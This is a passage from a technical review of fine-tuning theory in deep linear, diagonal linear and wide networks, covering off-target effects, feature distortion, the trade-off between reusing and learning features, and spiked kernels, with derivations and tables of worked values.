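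The scaling factor appears because only the first layer acts directly on the input. Its gradient lies in the span of the training inputs, so its weights in directions orthogonal to that span never change. The later layers do change, and they multiply the first layer's output. Balance ties the size of the later layers to the size of the whole product, which fixes the factor. With $L=1$ there are no later layers, so the factor is one. As $L$ goes to infinity, it tends to $\lVert w^*_\parallel\rVert/\lVert w_{0\parallel}\rVert$, the ratio of the new weight norm to the old one within the span.

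For example, suppose a model with two input coordinates has pretrained weights $w_0=(1,1)$, and the fine-tuning data vary only along the first coordinate, where a weight of 2 fits them. Linear regression ends at $(2,1)$. A balanced network with two layers ends at about $(2,1.30)$, one with three layers at $(2,1.45)$, and the infinitely deep limit at $(2,2)$. The change in the second weight is a correct generalization beyond the data if the true function is $(2,2)$, but it damages a weight that was already correct if the true function is $(2,1)$. In the regression example at the start, fine-tuning left every direction absent from the data unchanged, which is no longer true once the model has a second layer. This is the simplest solved case of an off-target effect, since the change on unseen inputs follows from the pretrained weights, the data and the depth.

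Shachaf and colleagues emphasize the cases where depth helps. If the two tasks differ only in scale, the infinitely deep network reaches zero error from a single example, while the error of linear regression still depends on the amount of data. With Gaussian inputs, their error bound for regression grows with the squared distance between $w^*$ and $w_0$. For the infinitely deep network, the bound depends on the size of $w^*$ and the difference in direction between the two vectors, but not on the size of $w_0$. In their simulations, depth made no difference when the two tasks had about the same scale and helped more as the scales diverged, even in networks of modest depth.

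The result of fine-tuning depends on the covariance of the inputs as well as the distance between the tasks. In the one-layer case, Shachaf and colleagues compared pairs of source and target vectors separated by the same distance, using 1,000-dimensional inputs with 50 high-variance directions. When the source and target differed only along those 50 directions, the error fell to zero with well under 1,000 examples. When they differed only along the other 950, the error was lower with very few examples but fell more slowly.

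Developers often freeze the early layers so that training on a small dataset cannot spoil them. In a balanced linear network pretrained from tiny weights, the product of the early layers is a rank-one matrix, which passes on only the component of the input along $w_0$. If those layers stay frozen, the network can only compute $c\,(w_0\cdot x)$ for some constant $c$, and more data cannot reduce the error below what the best $c$ gives. Shachaf and colleagues saw the same failure in a two-layer network that started from small weights but was not exactly balanced. To keep more directions available, they suggest pretraining from larger weights or on several tasks.

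### When the pretrained features overlap with the new task

Lampinen and Ganguli (2018) gave an analytic theory of transfer learning in deep linear networks. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024) object in *Features are fate* that this theory and several similar works, including that of Shachaf and colleagues, calculate only the error after transfer. To know whether pretraining helped, one has to subtract that error from the error of the same network trained from scratch on the same data.

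Tahir and colleagues give $w_0$ and $w^*$ length one and vary the angle $\alpha$ between them. The inputs are Gaussian, there are $\nu$ examples per input dimension, and pretraining has unlimited data and starts from tiny weights. It therefore leaves a single feature, the direction of $w_0$. With noise-free labels and $\nu<1$, the expected errors are:

- training from scratch: $1-\nu$
- training only the readout: $\sin^2\alpha$, plus a term that vanishes as the number of examples grows
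- fine-tuning all the layers: $(1-\nu)(2-2\cos\alpha)$

The first and third are the regression formula from the beginning, with starting points of zero and $w_0$ respectively. Depth has no effect here because the two tasks have the same scale, so the factor in Shachaf's theorem equals one. The table gives the formulas' values for two angles. A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.

| Angle | Examples per dimension | From scratch | Readout only | All layers |
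|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 45° | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 70° | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 70° | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

Training only the readout beats training from scratch when $\nu<\cos^2\alpha$, so it loses its advantage once there are enough new data. Full fine-tuning beats training from scratch only if $\cos\alpha>1/2$, an angle below 60°, for any $\nu<1$. Beyond $\nu=1$ only one weight vector minimizes the training error, so in this model full fine-tuning and training from scratch end at the same function, and pretraining has no effect on it.

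Label noise can make pretraining appear to help even at an angle of 90°, where the pretrained feature is useless, because an unregularized network trained from scratch on noisy labels does extremely badly near $\nu=1$. Tahir and colleagues removed this artefact in simulations by adding weight decay to the training from scratch.

They also prove that the distance between the two datasets does not predict transfer. For any task that a given set of features can express, the same features can express another task whose data distribution is arbitrarily far away, for instance because its labels are much larger. A network with those features only has to relearn its readout to switch tasks. For alignment, this suggests that the difference between the fine-tuning and pretraining data would be a weak guide to side effects, and that a useful measurement would have to be made inside the network.

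To check the picture in a nonlinear case, Tahir and colleagues pretrained a two-layer network of 1,000 neurons on a target function with some of its 100 neurons missing, then trained only the readout on the full target. From the part of the target that the pretrained features could not express, they predicted approximately how much data a network trained from scratch needed to outperform the pretrained one. The prediction improved with larger datasets, but it relied on a measured error curve for training from scratch, because no theory supplied one. Pretraining no longer did harm when they pretrained networks between the lazy and rich regimes. Diagonal linear networks allow an exact calculation of that trade-off.

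### How a new readout distorts good features

Fine-tuning can spoil pretrained features even when they are exactly right. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies a network with good pretrained features and a new readout whose weights start out random or zero, which is the usual way to adapt an image model to new labels. The training inputs cover only some directions, and the test inputs include others.

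A two-dimensional example shows the whole mechanism. Let the true function be $x_1+x_2$ and let the network compute $v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$. Pretraining has found the perfect feature, $b_1=b_2=1$, so the correct readout is $v=1$. The only training example is $x=(1,0)$ with label 1. If we train only the readout, $v$ goes to 1 and the network is correct on every input.

When all three weights train, the gradient for $b_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is zero, so $b_2$ stays at 1. The weights $v$ and $b_1$ change together, keeping $b_1^2-v^2$ constant, until $vb_1=1$. The table gives the end point for four starting values of the readout.

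| Starting $v$ | Final $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Output at $(1,0)$ | Output at $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| −2 | −1.82 | −0.55 | 1 | −1.82 |

The correct output is 1 in both columns. Every run fits the training example perfectly, but the three that start with the wrong readout are wrong on the unseen direction. The worst of them gets the sign wrong, because training flipped the sign of $b_1$ to match a negative readout and left $b_2$ unchanged. In these three runs $v$ never passes through 1, so stopping early would not have helped.

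Kumar and colleagues prove the general version for two-layer linear networks. If the features are good enough, the error on unseen directions stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning with a new readout, and the bound grows with the readout's initial error. Training the readout first removes the problem when the features are perfect, because the network then already fits the data and fine-tuning does not change the weights. Kumar and colleagues do not give an upper bound on the error of this two-stage method when the features are imperfect.

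They then tested image classifiers on ten benchmarks whose test images differ from the training images, such as sketches in training and photographs in testing. The accuracies are averages over the datasets.

| Method | Images like the training data | Images unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the readout | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Readout first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

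Training only the readout beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The two exceptions were designed to closely resemble the original data. Stopping each run where it did best on the shifted images barely changed the comparison, with full fine-tuning at 61.3% and the readout alone at 67.1%. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of training-like images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted features moved less, as the theory predicts, but the difference is far smaller than in the linear model, where the features of unseen directions do not move at all. Training the readout before fine-tuning cut both movements to about 0.001.

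The advantage also depends on the quality of the features. With a weaker pretrained model, full fine-tuning did better on both the familiar images (96% to 92%) and the shifted images (71% to 66%) of that dataset. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model normally keeps the pretrained output layer, so it does not begin with the random readout that causes the damage here. It may still begin with a readout that fits the new task badly, which is enough to cause the damage in the example with $v=2$.

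## Diagonal linear networks and the trade-off between reusing and learning features

A dense linear network with one output, pretrained from tiny weights, has only one feature that a new task can reuse, the direction of $w_0$. The diagonal linear network that Anguita and colleagues solve has a separate feature for each input coordinate, so fine-tuning can reuse some features, drop others and learn new ones.

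### The network and its tasks

The output is $\beta\cdot x$, and the coefficient of coordinate $d$ is

$$\beta_d=v_d^+w_d^+-v_d^-w_d^-.$$

Each coordinate has its own first-layer weights $w$ and readout weights $v$. The positive and negative pathways let the network start at $\beta=0$ without getting stuck there. Learning a feature means growing the first-layer weight on its coordinate.

The starting weights involve three choices. Before pretraining, the two pathways are identical, with first-layer weight $w$ and readout weight $v$ in every coordinate. The absolute scale is $c=w^2+v^2$, and the relative scale is $\lambda=(w^2-v^2)/c$, which lies between −1 and 1. (The relative scale is the previous section's layer imbalance with its sign reversed, divided by $c$.) After pretraining, Anguita and colleagues reset every readout weight to a third chosen value, $\gamma$, and replace both first-layer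 weights in each coordinate with their sum, $w_d^++w_d^-$. The network then keeps its features but outputs zero when fine-tuning begins. Without this rebalancing of the two pathways, fine-tuning would also favour coefficients with the same sign as in pretraining.

Both tasks are sparse. In the standard pretraining task, each coordinate is active with probability 0.1, and active coordinates have coefficients of $\pm1/\sqrt{0.1}\approx\pm3.16$. In the fine-tuning task, a coordinate is active with one probability if pretraining used it and with another if it didn't. These two probabilities set the overlap between the tasks and the sparsity of the new one. Inputs are Gaussian, labels are noise-free, and both stages train to zero error. In most of the analysis, pretraining has at least as many examples as dimensions, which is enough to recover its target exactly.

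### Fine-tuning as a penalty

Let $s_d$ be the squared first-layer weight plus the squared readout weight in coordinate $d$ when fine-tuning starts, and let $\beta_d^{\text{pre}}$ be the pretrained coefficient. Then

$$s_d=c\,(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\beta_d^{\text{pre}}/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2.$$

The theorem of Anguita and colleagues is that, among all the vectors that fit the data, gradient flow ends at the one with the smallest total penalty $\sum_d q(\beta_d;s_d)$, where

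$$q(\beta;s)=\frac s2\left(1-\sqrt{1+\frac{\beta^2}{s^2}}+\frac{\beta}{s}\,\text{arcsinh}\frac{\beta}{s}\right).$$

(They write it in terms of $k=4s^2$. Their printed formula has half as much $\gamma^2$ as their derivation gives, which makes no difference when $\gamma=0$.)

To prove this, let $g_d$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $\beta_d$, and let $h_d$ be minus its integral over training time. Solving the gradient flow equations for the four weights of a coordinate gives $\beta_d=s_d\sinh(2h_d)$. Each $g_d$ is a weighted sum of the values that coordinate $d$ takes in the training examples, with the same weights for every coordinate, so $h=X^\top a$ for some vector $a$, where the rows of $X$ are the examples. Therefore $\frac12\text{arcsinh}(\beta_d/s_d)=(X^\top a)_d$. The left side is the derivative of $q$, so the equation is the condition for a minimum of the total penalty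 among vectors that fit the data. The penalty is convex, so the minimum is unique.

The penalty is close to $\beta^2/4s$ when $|\beta|$ is much smaller than $s$, and close to $\frac{|\beta|}{2}\big(\ln\frac{2|\beta|}{s}-1\big)$ when $|\beta|$ is much larger. The first is the lazy penalty described earlier. The second is nearly proportional to $|\beta|$ and is the rich penalty, which favours sparse solutions. What the network learned in a coordinate during pretraining therefore affects both the size and the shape of the penalty there.

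Suppose $c=0.001$, $\lambda=0$ and $\gamma=0$, and fine-tuning needs a coefficient of 3.16. In a coordinate that pretraining used at the same size, $s_d\approx3.16$ and the penalty is about 0.74. In an unused coordinate, $s_d=0.002$ and the penalty is about 11.2, some 15 times the penalty for reuse. This ratio grows as the network starts smaller. With $c=10^{-6}$, the penalty is 22.1 in the unused coordinate and still 0.74 in the used one. With $c=1$, the penalties are 1.09 and 0.56, a ratio of about two.

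The formula also predicts a simple off-target effect. Suppose two coordinates take equal values in every fine-tuning example, but pretraining used only one of them. Both have the same $h_d$, so training divides the required coefficient between them in proportion to $s_d$. In the case above, the pretrained coordinate receives 99.94% of it. On a new input where the two coordinates differ, the network's output therefore depends almost entirely on the pretrained one, whether or not the developer intended that. Explaining emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning produces broad bad behaviour, would require a similar calculation for features whose sizes nobody knows in advance.

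### The trade-off

Anguita and colleagues describe the penalty with two numbers, both taken from Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, the work that introduced this analysis. The sparsity order is the percentage by which the penalty rises when the fine-tuned coefficient grows by one percent. An order of 2 corresponds to a squared penalty, and an order of 1 to an absolute-value penalty. The pretraining dependence is the percentage change in the penalty when the pretrained coefficient grows by one percent. It is 0 if pretraining has no effect and −1 if the penalty is inversely proportional to the pretrained coefficient. In symbols,

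$$\text{order}=\frac{\partial\log q}{\partial\log|\beta_d|},\qquad \text{dependence}=\frac{\partial\log q}{\partial\log|\beta_d^{\text{pre}}|}.$$

A network that could both reuse pretrained features and select sparsely among them would have an order of 1 and a dependence of −1. This is impossible because the two numbers always add up to between 1 and 2.

To see why, start with the order. The slope of the penalty, $\frac12\text{arcsinh}(\beta/s)$, starts at zero and rises ever more slowly as $\beta$ grows. The area under such a curve is at most that of the enclosing rectangle and at least half of it, which puts the order between 1 and 2. Next, doubling both $\beta$ and $s$ doubles the penalty, so the percentage effects of $\beta$ and $s$ add up to one, and the effect of $s$ is $1-\text{order}$. Finally, let $r$ be the percentage by which $s_d$ rises when the pretrained coefficient grows by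 one percent. The formula for $s_d$ gives a value of $r$ between 0 and 1. The dependence is then $r(1-\text{order})$, and

$$\text{order}+\text{dependence}=1+(1-r)(\text{order}-1),$$

which lies between 1 and 2.

Lippl and Lindsey had found the special case in which the sum is exactly one. They took the starting weights before pretraining to be infinitesimal, so that, with a zero readout, $s_d=|\beta_d^{\text{pre}}|$ and $r=1$. They called the result a conservation law, since any gain in sparsity then comes with an equal loss of dependence on pretraining. In the general theory of Anguita and colleagues, a network can also have little of either, with an order near 2 and a dependence near 0. They name three limiting regimes and an intermediate one.

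| Regime | Order | Dependence | Penalty | How to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | 1 | 0 | sum of absolute values | $\lambda\to-1$, $\gamma\to0$ |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | 2 | −1 | sum of $\beta_d^2/\lvert\beta_d^{\text{pre}}\rvert$ | $c\to0$, $\lambda\to1$ |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | 2 | 0 | sum of squares | $c\to\infty$ or $\gamma\to\infty$ |
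| Rich, dependent on pretraining | below 2 | below 0 | between the others | small $c$ and $\gamma$, intermediate $\lambda$ |

In coordinates that pretraining did not use, the dependence is always zero, and only the order can vary.

Changing the relative scale moves the network along the trade-off. The next table gives the formulas' values for $c=0.001$ and $\gamma=0$. The coefficient is 3.16 in fine-tuning, and the used coordinate has the same coefficient in pretraining.

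| $\lambda$ | Cost if used | Cost if unused | Order (used) | Dependence (used) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 10.1 | 1.96 | −0.96 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 11.2 | 1.89 | −0.89 |
| −0.9 | 3.31 | 14.8 | 1.43 | −0.43 |
| −0.999 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

$\lambda$ has no effect on the function that pretraining learns in this network, but it changes how the layers share that function. Anguita and colleagues explain that when $\lambda$ is strongly negative, the readout dominates, so the first-layer features stay comparatively small. At scales as small as $c=0.001$, however, the first-layer weights are not small. With $\lambda=-0.9$, pretraining leaves a used coordinate with first-layer weights of about 1.51 in one pathway and −0.94 in the other. The rebalancing step adds these weights, which cancels most of the feature. Lippl and Lindsey call the need for this kind of step an idiosyncrasy of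 diagonal networks, so if relative scale had the same effect in a deep network, the reason would probably be different.

### From the penalty to the error

The penalty determines which solution training selects. To get that solution's error on fresh examples, Anguita and colleagues use the replica method, which reduces a problem with $D$ unknown coefficients to a problem with one. Let $\nu$ be the number of fine-tuning examples per dimension and $\mathcal E$ the unknown error per coordinate. Take a true coefficient, add Gaussian noise of variance $\mathcal E/\nu$ to get $y$, and estimate the coefficient by minimizing

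$$\frac{(y-\beta)^2}{2\theta}+q(\beta;s).$$

The noise represents interference from the other coefficients, which training estimates at the same time. Two conditions fix $\mathcal E$ and $\theta$. The mean squared error of the estimate must equal $\mathcal E$, and a unit change in $y$ must move the estimate by $\nu$ on average.

The lazy regime without pretraining dependence can be solved by hand. The penalty is quadratic and the same for every coefficient, so the estimate is a fixed multiple of $y$, and the second condition sets that multiple to $\nu$. Since the true coefficients have a mean square of one, the first condition becomes $\mathcal E=(1-\nu)^2+\nu\mathcal E$, which gives $\mathcal E=1-\nu$. Linear regression from a zero start has the same error, so pretraining does not reduce the error in this regime. For other penalties, Anguita and colleagues solve the two conditions numerically.

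The reduction to one coefficient has no general proof, although Bayati and Montanari confirmed formulas of this kind for the absolute-value penalty. As a check, Anguita and colleagues trained diagonal networks with 5,000 input coordinates, using 14 random seeds.

The best regime depends on how the coordinates used in pretraining and fine-tuning overlap. If the tasks share no coordinates, the network does best near the rich, pretraining-independent regime. If they use identical coordinates, the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime is best. The rich, pretraining-dependent regime is best when fine-tuning needs only a small subset of the pretrained coordinates, for example a tenth of them, because the network then has to discard most of the coordinates it could easily reuse.

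Imperfect pretraining changes this. With very little pretraining data, $\lambda$ hardly matters, because there is little to reuse. With more data, but still fewer examples than dimensions, a negative $\lambda$ can lower the error even when the two tasks use the same coordinates, because it lets fine-tuning correct features that pretraining learned badly.

### Rescaling the weights of deep networks

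Lippl and Lindsey called the intermediate regime nested feature selection and proposed reaching it by shrinking all the weights after pretraining. In a diagonal network with $\gamma=0$, halving the weights divides $s_d$ by four. If the two tasks need coefficients of the same size, the order falls from about 1.9 to 1.6 and the dependence weakens from −0.9 to −0.6. In their simulations, the pretraining task used 40 coordinates and the new task used a subset of them. Smaller subsets were substantially easier to learn only after the weights were rescaled.

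Lippl and Lindsey also studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. In these networks, a feature can rotate as well as grow during fine-tuning. Their penalty assumes that training minimizes the squared change in the weights, which gradient descent does not do in general. The networks selected sparse subsets of pretrained features without any rescaling, although Lippl and Lindsey note that they saw this before deriving the penalty that accounts for it. Fine-tuning also beat training from scratch when the new features were similar but not identical to the old ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.9.

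Both groups tested their ideas on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. They pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on the other two. Lippl and Lindsey found that shrinking the weights before fine-tuning improved accuracy. In a vision transformer, scaling the weights up or down reduced accuracy. Measurements of its hidden layers suggested that the transformer was already in the nested regime at its normal scale. The theory does not predict which scale a given architecture needs.

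To imitate a negative relative scale, Anguita and colleagues multiplied the weights of the embedding layer and the first three of the network's four main stages by a factor below one before pretraining. They repeated the random class split 50 times according to the main text, though the appendix gives 30 random seeds. Smaller factors improved accuracy after fine-tuning, but not in a consistent order. Some factors swapped places, though they report that these differences are not statistically significant. Larger weights throughout the network reduced accuracy, and smaller weights in the final layer at the start of fine-tuning raised it for intermediate numbers of examples.

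They also looked for the predicted regime inside the network. If fine-tuning selects among pretrained features, the hidden representation should occupy fewer dimensions afterwards, and nearly all of them should come from pretraining. The last layer showed this pattern for each of the three changes. Smaller factors still helped with the Adam optimizer, though slightly less, and they also helped with a 60/40 split of the classes and with photographs of house numbers as the fine-tuning task.

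These results agree with the direction the theory predicts, but they test it only loosely. Anguita and colleagues did not control the sparsity of the tasks or the overlap between them, which determine the best regime. ResNets also use batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations and so cancels most of the effect of multiplying its weights by a constant. The remaining effect is mainly a change in the effective learning rate, which could affect accuracy by itself.

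The test closest to language models used a transformer with one hidden layer. It was pretrained for a million steps on modular addition and multiplication (arithmetic on remainders) with moduli 33, 145 and 194, then fine-tuned for 32,000 steps on one of these operations with nine moduli. The fine-tuning operation is addition in the paper's text but multiplication in a figure caption. Across 25 seeds, smaller embedding weights before pretraining generally gave lower error. Moduli that shared no prime factor with the pretraining moduli were noticeably harder, which fits the idea that the network had learned features tied to the prime factors it was pretrained on.

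### Starting from the pretrained predictor

Resetting the output to zero is unrealistic for language models, which normally keep their output layer. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, drop the reset. Their network has a single pathway, $\beta_d=u_dv_d$, and fine-tuning starts exactly at the pretrained coefficients. They study the limit in which the two layers become perfectly balanced. In that limit, and up to an overall factor, the penalty is

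$$R(\beta)=\sum_{d\ \text{unused}}|\beta_d|+\sum_{d\ \text{used}}\big(|\beta_d|-\text{sign}(\beta_d^{\text{pre}})\,\beta_d\big).$$

A coordinate used in pretraining incurs no penalty as long as its coefficient keeps the pretrained sign, whatever the coefficient's size. Reversing the sign incurs a penalty of $2|\beta_d|$, twice that of a new feature. Dominé and colleagues found the same obstacle in balanced two-layer networks, which cannot reverse the sign of a learned relationship.

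The penalty leads to a count of how many examples fine-tuning needs. Let the true function use $K$ of the $D$ coordinates. Let $m$ be the number of these that pretraining either missed or learned with the wrong sign, and let $f$ be the number of spurious coordinates that it learned. With noise-free labels and Gaussian inputs, Declèves and colleagues prove that fine-tuning recovers the true function exactly, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of examples is at least a constant times

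$$K+f+m\log D+\log(1/\delta).$$

The factor $\log D$ applies only to the $m$ coordinates that training has to find or relearn, because it comes from searching among all $D$ coordinates. With $D=10{,}000$, $K=100$ and no spurious features, $K+m\log D$ is about 192 if the starting point already has 90 of the coordinates right, and about 1,021 if it has none of them.

Noisy labels require early stopping, since a network trained to zero error fits the noise too. Declèves and colleagues describe the path of training with a variable for each coordinate that moves between −1 and 1 at a speed set by the gradient. A coefficient can differ from zero only while its variable is at one of the ends. Unused coordinates start at 0. Used ones start at the end that matches their pretrained sign, so a true coordinate with the wrong sign has twice as far to go as a missing one. Training avoids new spurious features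 if every true coordinate arrives before any irrelevant one does. They prove that this happens with high probability when the number of examples exceeds a constant times

$$K+f+m^2+mf+m\log(D/\delta),$$

provided that the true coefficients are of comparable size and the noise is not too large relative to them. They suspect that a sharper proof would remove $m^2$ and $mf$.

A developer can also compute a stopping time from the data. Before an unused coordinate enters, the developer compares its gradient with a threshold and ends training if the gradient is below it. Setting the threshold requires an upper bound on $m+f$, which the developer would have to guess. In one simulated run without early stopping, 40 of the 300 coordinates mattered, and the test loss was lowest at the 33rd step of the path. By the end, the loss was more than 2,000 times higher and 297 coefficients were nonzero.

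Spurious features that the network inherits from pretraining are harder to remove. There is no penalty for keeping them with their old sign, so the guarantee for noisy data rules out new spurious features but not inherited ones. Declèves and colleagues note that a larger dataset cannot in general fix this. This is the unfavourable case for a developer who fine-tunes a model to remove something it learned in pretraining. The weighted Lasso, a standard regression method whose explicit penalty is lower but not zero on pretrained coordinates, does remove inherited spurious features under similar conditions. In simulations with 200 trials per setting, fine-tuning's chance of finding exactly the right coordinates dropped sharply as the number missed in pretraining grew, while the weighted Lasso's declined more gradually.

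## Wide networks trained on two tasks in turn

In a diagonal network, the possible features are the input coordinates, and training only changes their sizes. A neuron in an ordinary hidden layer computes its feature from a weight vector that can turn in any direction, so a solvable model has to track the directions of these vectors. This is possible in extremely wide networks, because one set of equations then describes every neuron.

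### Equations for one typical neuron

Take a network with $D$ inputs and one hidden layer of $N$ neurons. A neuron with input weights $w$ has activation $h(x)=w\cdot x/\sqrt D$ and readout weight $z$, and the network's output is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\gamma N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i\,\phi(h_i(x)),$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. A small $\gamma$ makes training lazy and a large one makes it rich. Lauditi and colleagues use one value, $\gamma_1$, for pretraining and another, $\gamma_2$, for fine-tuning.

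Each neuron supplies a fraction $1/N$ of the output. As $N$ goes to infinity, the training errors depend only on averages over all the neurons, and these averages stop fluctuating. Every neuron therefore responds to the same error signals. Let $\Delta_\mu=y_\mu-f(x_\mu)$ be the error on example $\mu$. With a squared loss, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dh(x)}{dt}=\gamma z\sum_\mu\Delta_\mu\,\phi'(h(x_\mu))\,\frac{x\cdot x_\mu}{D},\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=\gamma\sum_\mu\Delta_\mu\,\phi(h(x_\mu)),$$

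and the output is $f(x)=\langle z\,\phi(h(x))\rangle/\gamma$. The angle brackets average over the random starting values of $h$ and $z$, which are Gaussian. The sums run over the pretraining examples in the first stage and over the fine-tuning examples in the second. Pretraining affects fine-tuning only through the joint distribution of $h$ and $z$ that it leaves behind.

To solve the equations, Lauditi and colleagues draw 50,000 random starting neurons and move them forward in small steps, recomputing the errors from the neurons' average at each step. This gives a numerical prediction for a given pair of datasets rather than a formula.

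A second hidden layer makes the calculation much harder, because a large random matrix connects the two hidden layers. Every training step uses this matrix twice, once to compute activations and once, transposed, to send errors back. A neuron's activation therefore depends on how earlier activations responded to earlier errors. Lauditi and colleagues write down the equations for any depth, but these involve correlations between every pair of examples at every pair of times, across both stages. With 1,000 examples and 100 time steps, one table of these correlations has 10 billion entries. In a finite network, the weights at the end of pretraining determine everything that follows, but at infinite width a short statistical summary of them is no longer enough to do so.

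### The spiked kernel

The equations become solvable by hand if $\phi(h)=h$, so that the network is linear. Suppose the inputs are isotropic Gaussian, and pretraining has unlimited data with labels $u\cdot x$, where $u$ is a unit vector. All the error lies along $u$, so the neurons' input weights change only in that direction. Let $a$ be a neuron's weight along $u$. In suitable units,

$$\frac{da}{dt}=q\,z,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=q\,a,$$

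where $q(t)$ is proportional to the remaining error and has the same value for every neuron. The averages $\langle a^2\rangle$ and $\langle z^2\rangle$ both start at 1 and grow at the same rate. Writing $A$ for either of them and $b=\langle az\rangle$, we get $dA/dt=2qb$ and $db/dt=2qA$, so $A^2-b^2$ stays at its starting value of 1. Pretraining ends when the output strength $b/\gamma_1$ reaches 1. At that point $A=\sqrt{1+\gamma_1^2}$, while the average squared weight in every other direction is still 1.

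The inner product of the hidden features at two inputs is therefore proportional to

$$x^\top(I+\chi\,uu^\top)\,x',\qquad \chi=\sqrt{1+\gamma_1^2}-1.$$

This is a spiked kernel. It treats all input directions alike except $u$, which pretraining has amplified. Lazy pretraining leaves no spike, and pretraining with $\gamma_1=\sqrt8$ leaves one of strength 2.

Lauditi and colleagues then freeze the hidden layer and train the readout on a new task with labels $\beta\cdot x$, where $\beta$ also has length one. The network's output starts at zero, and training uses $\nu<1$ examples per input dimension. The alignment of the two tasks is $\alpha=u\cdot\beta$. The paper's path-integral calculation describes both the course of training and the final loss, but the final loss has a simpler derivation.

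Training the readout to zero error selects, among the weight vectors $w$ that fit the data, the one with the smallest $w^\top(I+\chi uu^\top)^{-1}w$. This cost equals $\lVert w\rVert^2-\frac{\chi}{1+\chi}(u\cdot w)^2$, so weight along $u$ is cheaper than weight in other directions. As before, let $\parallel$ mark the part of a vector in the span of the training inputs and $\perp$ the rest. The data fix $w_\parallel=\beta_\parallel$. The cheapest choice for the rest is some multiple of $u_\perp$, say $k\,u_\perp$. In the proportional limit the span contains a fraction $\nu$ of the squared length of any fixed vector, so up to a constant the cost is

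$$(1-\nu)k^2-\frac{\chi}{1+\chi}\big(\nu\alpha+(1-\nu)k\big)^2.$$

It is smallest at $k=\chi\nu\alpha/(1+\chi\nu)$. The test loss is the squared error in the unseen directions, $\lVert\beta_\perp-k\,u_\perp\rVert^2=(1-\nu)(1-2\alpha k+k^2)$, which simplifies to

$$\mathcal L=(1-\nu)\left[1-\alpha^2+\frac{\alpha^2}{(1+\chi\nu)^2}\right].$$

The factor $1-\nu$ is the loss without pretraining. The bracket is never above 1, so in this model pretraining on unlimited data never increases the loss. With $\chi=2$ and half as many examples as dimensions ($\nu=0.5$), the loss is 0.5 without pretraining, 0.125 at alignment 1 and 0.406 at alignment 0.5. The table gives more values for this $\nu$.

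| Spike strength | Alignment 1 | Alignment 0.5 | Alignment 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feature learning) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.406 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.376 | 0.500 |
| Infinite, other directions kept | 0 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Collapsed to one direction | 0 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

At alignment 0.5, the fully fine-tuned network of Tahir and colleagues does no better than one trained from scratch, because it keeps its old predictions unchanged wherever the new data don't constrain them. In the spiked model, the new data determine how much of the old direction the network uses.

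### Collapse and limited pretraining data

The last row of the table describes extreme feature learning, where $\gamma_1$ goes to infinity or pretraining starts from tiny balanced weights. The hidden layer then passes on only $u\cdot x$. This is the single-feature network of Tahir and colleagues with only its readout trained, and its loss is $1-\alpha^2$ regardless of the number of fine-tuning examples. At alignment $\alpha = 0.5$ the loss is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for training from scratch with half as many examples as dimensions.

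The last two rows differ because a network with a huge spike can still learn the other directions, though very slowly. Its readout learns the amplified direction roughly $\chi$ times as fast as the rest, so the loss at alignment 0.5 drops quickly to about 0.75 and approaches 0.375 only much later. A developer who stops fine-tuning early would get almost the collapsed result.

With limited pretraining data, the network also amplifies a direction $g$ that reflects accidents of the sample. Lauditi and colleagues write the matrix inside the kernel as

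$$I+c_2\,uu^\top+c_3\,gg^\top+c_1\,(ug^\top+gu^\top).$$

The coefficient $c_2$ measures the signal and $c_3$ the noise. The crosstalk coefficient $c_1$ tilts the amplified direction away from $u$. If the new task is identical to the old one and unrelated to $g$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=(1-\nu)\,\frac{(1+c_3\nu)^2+c_1^2\nu^2}{\big((1+c_2\nu)(1+c_3\nu)-c_1^2\nu^2\big)^2}.$$

Without crosstalk, $c_3$ cancels, so noise alone does not raise the loss here. Crosstalk always raises it. Lauditi and colleagues use an approximation for strong feature learning instead of solving for the coefficients. With half as many pretraining examples as dimensions and $\chi=2$, the approximation gives 0.5 for all three coefficients. At $\nu=0.5$ the loss is then 0.361, compared with 0.125 after unlimited pretraining.

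They also conclude that limited pretraining data can make fine-tuning worse than training from scratch. The formula allows this, giving 0.604 when $c_1=0.5$ and the other two coefficients are zero, but a two-layer linear network cannot reach such a kernel. The argument that kept $A^2-b^2$ at 1 extends to all directions at once. If $K$ is the average of $ww^\top$ over the neurons and $b$ is the average of $zw$, gradient flow keeps $K^2-bb^\top$ equal to the identity matrix. The kernel therefore always has a single positive spike along the pretrained predictor, which forces $c_1^2=c_2c_3$. The earlier loss formula then applies, with $\alpha$ measured from the noisy predictor, and the loss never exceeds $1-\nu$. In this model, limited data reduce the benefit of pretraining, but they make fine-tuning worse than training from scratch only if the representation also collapses.

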